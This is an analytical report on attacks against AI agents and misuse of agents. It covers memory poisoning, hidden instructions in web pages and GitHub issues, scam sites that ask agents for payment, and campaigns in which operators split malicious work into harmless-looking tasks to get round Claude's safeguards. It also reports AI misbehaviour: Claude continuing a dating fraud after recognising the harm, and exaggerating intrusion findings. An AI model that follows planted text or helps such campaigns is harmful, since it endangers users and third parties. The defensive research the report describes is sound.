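In most of these attacks, the planted text affects the agent only while the agent is reading it. If the agent saves the text to memory, the text can also affect later conversations. Forcepoint X-Labs, a security research group, published an example in August 2026. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, where hidden text describes a company as the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a useful fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends that company.

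By then the user has little reason to connect the advice with the page, which may have changed or disappeared. A vendor's fix that blocks new false facts does not remove the ones agents saved earlier.

Memory can also defeat a defence that works within one session, such as taking tools away from an agent once it has read a stranger's text. Suppose an agent reads a malicious page, loses its sending tool and saves a note. If the harness later starts a new session with the tool restored and loads the note as the user's own information, the stranger can still influence the agent after the restriction has ended. To prevent this, the harness would have to record where each note came from and restrict the agent again whenever it reads one from an untrusted source.

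Forcepoint's example is a threat model, a reasoned account of how an attack could happen. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* says that researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The best-known figures come from MINJA, a 2025 academic study in which the attacker used an agent as an ordinary customer would, without direct access to its memory. The attacker planted false records in more than 95% of attempts and achieved the intended result in more than 70%. But MINJA tested small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, and a January 2026 paper on agents for health records described its conditions as idealised. The figures show that the attack is possible without special access, but they are a poor guide to how often it would work on a current product.

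Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and a note of whether the user confirmed it. The user would decide whether to accept a new claim that contradicts an old one, and bank details and security contacts would get extra scrutiny. TechRadar correctly objects that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how the agent treats a false fact that gets through. Recording the source would still help, because a harness could use it to limit what the agent does. Users can also review the memory settings and delete what they don't recognise, although few do.

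Planted messages and their effects can also spread from agent to agent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) summarises a two-week exercise by Shapira and colleagues in which 20 researchers tested agents that had email, chat and lasting memory, and documented unsafe behaviour passing between agents.

### What advisories leave out

Vendors' advisories are good evidence that a flaw existed, but they explain little. Microsoft's description of EchoLeak in the public record is one sentence, saying that AI command injection let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. For a later Copilot flaw, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* says that customers need to do nothing and does not give the cause. Customers who want to know which habits or settings created the risk therefore have to read the finder's account, bearing in mind the finder's commercial interest.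 Some flaws have no advisory. In mid-July, The Hacker News found none for either of the problems that Manifold had reported in Claude for Chrome, and neither had an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A count based on that catalogue would therefore miss them.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in about ten days in July 2026, which suggests that weaknesses were not hard to find. But researchers seldom publish failed attacks, so such cases can't show what share of products would have resisted.

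The value of a statement that nobody exploited a flaw also depends on who made it. Microsoft runs Copilot and could search its own records for signs of EchoLeak. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also marked exploitation of EchoLeak as "none", but it did so three days after the flaw became public, so the entry reflects only what was known then. For ShadowLeak, the statement came from Radware, which could not see OpenAI's servers. Radware had also pointed out that the stolen data left from those servers, where the victim's employer could not see it leave. Its research director, Pascal Geenens, said in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) that a company "wouldn't even know information was leaving". If that is right, Radware would probably have seen nothing even if criminals had used the flaw. OpenAI was in a better position to check, but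 in its statement to reporters it welcomed the research and did not say whether anyone else had found the flaw first.

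## Attacks on agents recorded outside the laboratory

Outsiders can search the public web for instructions planted for AI agents, though they usually can't search a company's servers for signs of an attack. An attacker who wants agents to find a page has to put it where researchers can find it too. In 2026 several groups searched the web for planted instructions and found thousands, but few that tried to steal anything.

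### Planted instructions on web pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine cases were mainly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and instructions for agents to stay away. A few were attempts to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and Google thought most of the authors were individuals running experiments or playing jokes.

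Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the totals, so the rise could be a few dozen instructions or many more. It also didn't report whether any agent had followed the instructions.

A single website can greatly affect such counts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions. These came from only 285 sites, because a site's operator can add the same text to every page. The sites' operators had written about four-fifths of the instructions.

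Targeted searches of two other indexes brought the total to 15,387. More than half were meant to make an AI system produce garbage, such as strings of random numbers. Thousands more were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, or to expose bots by getting them to include a particular word in a reply. About 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, a source or a person. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential information, which in nine cases was just the system's standing instructions.

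Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models on summarising pages that contained planted instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Most of the instructions in the collection were pranks or protests, so an agent that followed one would usually have done nothing worse than produce a bad summary.

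### Hidden text on GitHub

Agents on GitHub can be worth attacking because they often hold credentials that let them change a project's code, and they read bug reports that anyone with an account can submit. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 2,281 hidden passages addressed to AI agents. Two-thirds were notes from projects to their own agents, and 43 were attacks on other people's agents.

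| Search | Where the researchers looked | Planted or hidden instructions | Attempts to steal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Common Crawl, several months | Total not published | "A small number" |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus targeted searches | 15,387 | 13 |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub items | 2,281 | 19 |

Attempted theft was roughly ten times as common on GitHub as on the web, relative to the amount of material searched. The methods differed too much for a precise comparison, but a higher rate on GitHub makes sense because an attacker gains more from an agent that holds credentials.

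The attackers on GitHub also chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project itself ran, and 19 were in projects belonging to large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's setup files. In July 2026, for example, someone submitted an ordinary-looking bug report to the project for Google's Gemini coding tool, with hidden text meant to make the project's agent expose an access token.

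Other attacks were less serious. One account was responsible for 11 of them, all in its own projects, where it tried to make any visiting agent endorse and follow the account before starting work. Researchers may have carried out some of the 43. Nakibly and Babo excluded clearly labelled harmless tests, but they counted probes that sent data to collection services, since criminals can use them too.

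Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded once the researchers removed the hidden comments. A replay can't show whether the projects' own agents carried out the attacks at the time.

The study also gives a reason to distrust automated counts. In the last stage before human review, an AI classifier labelled 1,019 passages as attacks. Reviewers agreed with only 32 of these and found another 11 among passages the classifier had labelled as something else. The classifier's count was more than 20 times the reviewers' total of 43.

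### Pages that ask agents for money

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported finding websites built to take money from agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as documentation for a piece of programming software. Its operator had filled it with search terms so that agents working on coding problems would find it. Hidden text told the agent that it needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and the site accepted payment by card or in cryptocurrency. The operator also had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

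Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four models paid the site, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. There is no evidence that an agent outside the sandbox paid. The site operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small amount requested on the site. Human visitors could also see the payment options, so a matching payment would not have proved that an agent had made it.

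A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake site as genuine, each in a different version of the test. No model did so when it could compare the fake site with the real one.

Zscaler misleadingly called the results of its sandbox tests "measurable real-world impact". The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, then attributed financial losses to the campaigns, although Zscaler had reported none. Anyone who counts incidents from the monitor would therefore include victims for whom there is no evidence.

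Reports from different companies can also overlap. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had described similar sites in March in *Fooling AI Agents*, including one designed to make agents buy running shoes and another designed to make them send $5,000. The running-shoe site is also on Zscaler's list, so adding the two companies' findings would count it twice.

Unit 42 also found a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI ad-screening system approve it. It knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked against a real screening system. Unit 42 concluded that attackers are actively using prompt injection. Its evidence shows that they attempt it, but not how often they succeed.

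### Cases with victims

Confirmed victims are much harder to find. Darktrace, a security company with an interest in stressing the danger, counts only a handful in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026).

The clearest cases began with malicious software. In August 2025 attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software. When a programmer installed one, a script collected access keys and prompted any AI coding tools on the computer to look for more files worth stealing. It then posted the results in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts, where researchers could count them.

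The attackers compromised the host system before they used the agent. The script already had the programmer's privileges and could have searched the disk itself. Using the AI tool saved the attackers from writing a program to check all the places where people keep secrets. A coding tool that refused the search would have limited what the victims lost, but better resistance to planted web pages would not have protected them.

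In early 2026, researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons in the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Many posed as useful skills, such as ones for trading cryptocurrency, and led people to install programs that steal passwords. This count doesn't show how many people installed one. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET had seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets by July.

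Criminals also steal access to AI models. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes attackers who took over models that other people had left exposed online and used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Such attacks don't require fooling an agent with planted text, so they add to the number of victims but are not evidence that prompt injection works.

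### A supplier that planted instructions

The most recent case is unusual because the company responsible has admitted it. In early December 2026 a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had begun answering ordinary requests with text written for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) explains that the text contained a request for the user's login name and internet address, and for the agent's model, tools and instructions. The tool did not need this information to handle the developer's requests.

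Alibaba Cloud said the text was a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and that it would stop delivering such measures as prompts. This doesn't fully explain the text, because the developer also received it in reply to a single request. He supplied none of the information. Nothing published so far shows that another user's agent supplied any, and the company hasn't said whether it received any.

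A company may have good reasons to detect automated abuse, but this company could have blocked the requests without asking the customer's agent to disclose the customer's information. Discovery can also depend heavily on chance. The developer noticed because he examined the tool's output, and a user who read only the agent's final answer might not have.

### Criminals' interest in hijacking

Criminals have begun to sell tools for these attacks. In July 2026 Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described services that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing planted instructions. The services were advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month. The invitations are a particular concern because some calendars add them automatically, so an assistant may read one before its user has accepted it.

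The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not that the tools work. In one PDF that Proofpoint examined, the instruction to send out spreadsheets was in a part of the file that an agent might never read. Proofpoint called the methods experimental, and Underhill (2026) notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that the company had not established that criminals were using them widely.

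Proofpoint argues that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. This is plausible, because an attacker with a profitable phishing campaign would have to learn which victims use agents and what those agents can do. But the argument weakens as more people give agents access to their mail, and a $150 tool reduces how much an attacker has to learn.

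Other signs of interest are ambiguous. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight measured a 67% jump in criminals' discussion of AI agents. Some of that discussion must concern agents that criminals run themselves, so the jump is weak evidence of interest in hijacking other people's. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes a phishing email with hidden text that seemed designed to confuse AI systems for sorting suspicious messages. The researcher who found it could not rule out that the text was meaningless filler or a false trail.

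### Why hijackings may go unrecorded

A hijacked agent's log can look normal, so some victims may never investigate. Victims who do investigate need much more than a list of the agent's actions. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report of an attack on an agent should contain. The resulting list includes what the model read, its reasoning, its tool calls, any changes to its memory, and the person or agent that assigned the task. The text that misled an agent may exist only briefly, so a company that didn't save it may not be able to recover it.

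Saving everything also has drawbacks. The logs of a busy email assistant would contain a second copy of much of its user's correspondence. A thief could steal that copy, and privacy law gives companies reason not to keep it. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how to balance these concerns. They also warn that a compromised agent might alter its own logs, so companies need records that the agent cannot change.

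Each security company sees only some of the attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, draws on Google's investigations for clients, its own research and its Gemini models. Google would not normally learn that someone had hijacked a competitor's agent unless the victim asked it for help.

Some harmful actions also look like normal work, even to a careful observer. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports on research from August 2026 into agents inside corporate networks. The researchers found 120 domains with unclaimed references connected to llms.txt, a file that websites publish to guide AI systems. A criminal could use these references to get an agent to install malware. The company's log would show an agent following the documentation, as programmers routinely do.

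### What the law requires companies to report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this duty depends on harm, not on whether an attacker took control of the system. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that researchers reported privately, would therefore fall outside it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Many ordinary assistants will not count as high-risk.

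The Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that the logs must record tool calls or changes to memory. Six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually and the victim notices only after the damage is done. Under a separate EU code of practice, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

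Every US state requires organisations to notify people after certain leaks of personal data. This duty could apply if a hijacked assistant sent out customers' records, but probably not if it deleted its user's work or if the attack failed. Public authorities therefore have no complete count of hijackings, even where companies obey every rule.

### Rare or unseen

The small number of confirmed victims could mean that hijackings are rare or that people fail to notice them. For the public web, rarity is the better explanation, because two searches for planted text, which didn't depend on victims noticing anything, found few serious attempts among billions of pages. Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would have missed attacks in unfamiliar wording, but they would have had to miss a great many for rarity to be the wrong explanation.

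This reasoning doesn't apply to email. Researchers can't search other people's inboxes, calendars or private documents, and criminals are now selling tools for planting instructions there. Attackers on GitHub have already begun to study particular agents before writing to them, which is also some reason for concern. For an assistant that reads its user's mail, there is too little evidence to favour either explanation.

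Email providers could measure how often attacks are attempted by checking a random sample of incoming messages for instructions aimed at AI and publishing the rate. To measure how often attacks succeed, companies that run agents could examine a random sample of sessions in full. If a company examined a million sessions and found no hijackings, the true rate would probably be below three per million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company with a billion sessions a month could still have up to 3,000 hijackings a month. The calculation also assumes that investigators would recognise any hijacking in the sample.

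Decoys would avoid part of that problem. A company could place false passwords in test inboxes that its agents read, then watch for attempts to use them. An attempt would reveal a theft even if the agent's log looked normal. If providers found many planted instructions in email but nobody used the decoys, the agents' defences would probably be working. If they found almost no planted instructions, it would be more likely that few criminals were targeting agents yet.

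## Cases in which people used agents to attack others

A person who uses an agent to attack others usually leaves a better record than an outsider who hijacks one, because the instructions pass through an account that the model's provider can inspect. Most of what the public knows about these attacks therefore comes from providers, and much of the detail from Anthropic.

### Two cases from 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords inside victims' networks and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records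 to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

The criminal kept a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, which included a false story about testing networks under official support contracts. Anthropic's investigators discovered the campaign during their own search for threats. They banned the accounts, began building a classifier to detect this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. Anthropic didn't say whether any victim paid.

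In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude Code, along with ordinary open-source security tools. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators also claimed to work for a security firm testing defences.

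Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, an agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Claude often exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

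### The dispute over the espionage report

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* called these the main missing detail. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value".

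Others doubted the claims about autonomy. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why attackers should get such good results from models that refuse other users' requests or give them misleading answers. The article also questioned how useful the automation was if so few of the attacks succeeded.

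Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs but did not want to release them publicly. He also said that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and had reviewed Claude's findings before it moved to the next step. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

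Klein's answer helps interpret the 80–90% figure, which covers the tactical work of the intrusions but not the work of building the framework. Anthropic based the figure on the pace and volume of requests, but published neither the counts nor the method. Its first summary wrongly said that the agents had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing commands, though ordinary scanning software can match it.

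The low success rate is a weaker objection. If an attempt takes an operator only a few minutes of attention, a handful of successes in 30 attempts could be well worth the effort. A fair comparison would require knowing what the same people could have done with conventional tools. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that it had not provided this information.

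Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that the group wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better than the alternatives. Anthropic has since described many users in China who worked hard to get around its regional block.

Later evidence has answered some of the criticism. Anthropic's report of September 2026 included indicators for several new cases. In July 2026 Microsoft had independently described a technique that a group in one of those cases used to deliver malware through hotel wifi. This supports Anthropic's account of that group's methods, but without the logs, outsiders still cannot check how much of the work Claude did.

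### Break-ins in 2026

Anthropic disclosed several more intrusion campaigns in its September report. Here are four of them alongside the two from 2025:

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Known results | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 potentially affected | Six-figure ransom demands | Directed the agent |
| Chinese state espionage, 2025 | About 30 | A handful of break-ins | Built the framework and approved the main stages |
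| Russian espionage, 2026 | More than 20 | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records | Chose each target and adjusted the agents' instructions |
| Extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Total not published | Data from about 200 organisations through one supplier | Set goals and demanded payment |
| Espionage from Hunan, China, 2026 | About 50 | Student and citizen records | Developed the tools and took part in break-ins |
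| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 | One person ran the campaign |

The Russian group mainly sought information about Ukraine's government, its military and the companies that make its drones. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware. If one had, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders have traditionally slowed spies down by publishing ways to detect their tools, which forced the spies to build new ones. Automating the rebuilding lets spies overcome that defence with much less effort.

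ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to release it. After breaking into a software supplier, one suspected affiliate used agents to collect more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. The agents did nearly all the work. Another operator accidentally exposed the address of a server used in the thefts.

At least two members of the Hunan group were undergraduates. The group's agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The hacktivist worked alone and targeted European political parties, media and think-tanks. This person used stolen records to build a dark-web search engine where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name.

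Anthropic gives fewer details about how these operators presented their tasks, but it describes one Iranian case in which the operator split the development of surveillance malware into requests that looked like ordinary web programming. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, close to the rates in Anthropic's coding tests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the operator spread the work over smaller sessions, and the operator still obtained a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots.

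These campaigns are atypical of misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing tools, mostly malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

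The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also selected only accounts they had enough detail about, so the percentages don't describe all banned accounts or all attackers.

### Fraud and propaganda

A fraudster can profit from an agent that only holds conversations. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 false personas on a network of over 20 dating apps. In two weeks the personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid for messages and matches believing that the other users were human. The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three AI personas, for tasks Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls.

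The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, so the fraud wasn't visible in any single conversation. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, it recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued, including when a user disclosed a serious illness. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

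OpenAI has reported similar activity, though not all of it involves agents. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams, other fraud and four covert influence operations. Criminals often add AI to a business they already run. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to work more efficiently and make fewer mistakes.

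Influence operations have used agents to produce large quantities of material, often with little effect. One French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The agency changed its political position to suit each client. Investigators noticed that its sites published nearly identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Most of the articles they identified attracted little visible interest.

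Russian state media had more success reaching people because they already had audiences. Employees used Claude to edit and translate material that then appeared on established channels. Neither these cases nor Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns show whether an agent can change people's beliefs. The cases do suggest that finding an audience is harder than producing the material. However, Anthropic often interrupted operations while they were still being built, so some might have reached more people otherwise.

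Some operations deliberately target a small audience. In one, people linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also collected information on people inside Iran, including their arrest histories, which could endanger those people if it leaked.

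### Stolen accounts and keys

Companies that build products on an AI model usually connect to it with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer and determines who pays. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the customer's expense. Anthropic points out that a thief can also sell the key, or use it to make an attack appear to come from the key's owner.

The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software searched public code packages for keys that developers had left there by mistake, tested them and switched between the ones that worked, so that the malicious requests blended in with the key owners' requests. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That victim therefore risked paying for the attacks and being blamed for them.

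Thieves have several ways to get keys and accounts. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. Others disguise password-stealing malware as Claude Code. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold access to Claude at a discount, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

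Thieves can also get keys by hijacking an agent. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system handed over the company's keys for several AI services. The criminal used them to keep attacking that company and others, and then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

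Anthropic advises customers to protect AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their most important systems and to buy access only through authorised sellers. A spending limit would cap the bill, but a thief could still make the owner look responsible.

### What company reports leave out

Anthropic can investigate only the misuse of Claude that it notices. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations. One reseller used a service covered by such an agreement to hide biological research requests made by users in countries that Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and says it picked the most notable and novel ones.

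Attackers often use AI models from more than one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of their work. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, another model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third to edit pictures. The company that supplied the picture editor might have seen only someone improving a portrait.

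Comparing the number of cases that each company reports would therefore be misleading. Companies that look harder find more misuse, and those that publish nothing may have just as much as the others. Providers also have mixed motives, since reporting a sophisticated attack makes their models look powerful and their investigators look skilled. Evidence from victims' networks, such as Microsoft's description of the hotel wifi attacks, is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the provider's logs.

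Open-weight models are even harder to monitor. Their developers publish the model files, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, where the developer can't inspect conversations or ban accounts. Free attack frameworks such as PentAGI already supply much of the harness an attacker would otherwise have to build.

Most of the available evidence about misuse of open-weight models was found incidentally. For example, a Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for choosing military targets, and connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic learned about the internal model only because the researcher also used Claude. If the researcher had used only the internal model, no provider would have had a record. The number of cases in company reports therefore doesn't measure how common misuse of open-weight models is.

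### Monitoring, bans and identity checks

Monitoring an account over time can reveal a pattern that no single request shows, but often only after some harm has occurred. In a 2025 case, a Chinese operator used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure. In another case, malware that Claude wrote appeared on a public scanning site within two hours, so a review the next day would have been too late. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks some prohibited requests immediately on its most capable models.

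Bans hinder attackers, but determined ones come back. After Anthropic banned the biology reseller in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and says Alibaba quickly moved to a second set when it lost the first. No company has published a figure for how much bans reduce misuse overall.

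Sharing indicators of malicious activity can let a company act before an attack starts. In October 2024, a North Korean group that infects programmers through false job interviews opened four accounts with Anthropic. The group used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic banned two of the accounts automatically, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. This kept the group from using the accounts, but its wider campaign compromised more than 140 victims.

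Companies also exchange tips. OpenAI's warning about a banned user who had returned helped Anthropic find a propaganda campaign in Kenya. Sharing tips privately avoids alerting the attackers, but it prevents independent researchers from checking a company's claims, as in the dispute over the 2025 espionage report.

Identity checks make it harder to replace a banned account. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. But the criminal who attacked the 30 AI companies had built tools to defeat identity checks on other services. One tool let a victim complete a genuine check and then took over the verified session.

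Some users switched models in response to stricter controls, which is the best evidence that these controls affect behaviour. A researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu ended up using only Anthropic's weakest models, because its classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after the model's safeguards interfered. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they thought both had weaker safeguards. One company's controls can therefore push an attacker towards less capable models, but they achieve much less if a competitor offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards.

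## Tests of training and filters as defences

An outsider who plants instructions in an email does not need an account, so banning accounts will not stop them. Developers therefore try to make the agent harder to hijack. They train the model to ignore instructions from people with no right to give them, and they add filters, which are separate programs that look for planted text or dangerous actions. OpenAI has published detailed descriptions of the training, and Anthropic has published tests of its agents with and without filters.

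### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), an OpenAI paper, argued that models are vulnerable largely because they often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. It proposed training them to prioritise instructions by source. OpenAI's current ranking puts the model provider's instructions first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and last whatever tools return. An email that an assistant reads through an inbox tool therefore has the lowest rank.

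Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. The model should start with every possible response and work down from the highest rank. If *B* is the set of responses still allowed, and *C* is the set that would satisfy the next instruction, then the new allowed set is

*B* ∩ *C* if the two sets overlap, and *B* if they don't.

Suppose the provider forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it. The provider's instruction rules out every response that contains the PIN. No remaining response would satisfy the user, so the model should ignore the request. If the user instead asks for an answer in French, some of the remaining responses are in French, so the model should choose one of those.

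Read literally, this rule doesn't stop some indirect prompt injections. A user who asks for a summary of the morning's mail hasn't forbidden the assistant to forward a login code, so an email requesting the code doesn't conflict with any higher-ranking instruction. The assistant also needs a higher-ranking instruction not to take orders from emails, or to do only what the user's task requires. Even then, it has to judge what the user meant to allow, because users sometimes want it to act on an email.

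Guo and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, in a repeated cycle:

1. The researchers prepare a task with a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the response. The instruction might be never to reveal a certain password.
2. A second model, the attacker, writes a message for the slot. It finds out whether the message made the current version of GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, and revises it until it runs out of tries or decides to stop.
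3. GPT-5-Mini answers the attacker's final message several times, and the program scores each answer.
4. Reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour, makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The attacks get harder to resist because the attacker tests them on a model that keeps improving, even though the attacker doesn't learn from one task to the next.

The tasks are deliberately easy apart from the attack. The model might fail a hard task through lack of skill, and the training would teach the wrong lesson. Using a program as the judge also helps, because a model in training can learn to exploit an AI judge's mistakes.

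A model can also score well by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, the researchers included harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, average resistance rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on sensitive requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

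The full training raised the model's average resistance from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Its scores in science and mathematics stayed about the same, but it did slightly worse in ordinary conversation. Graders preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71% before the training.

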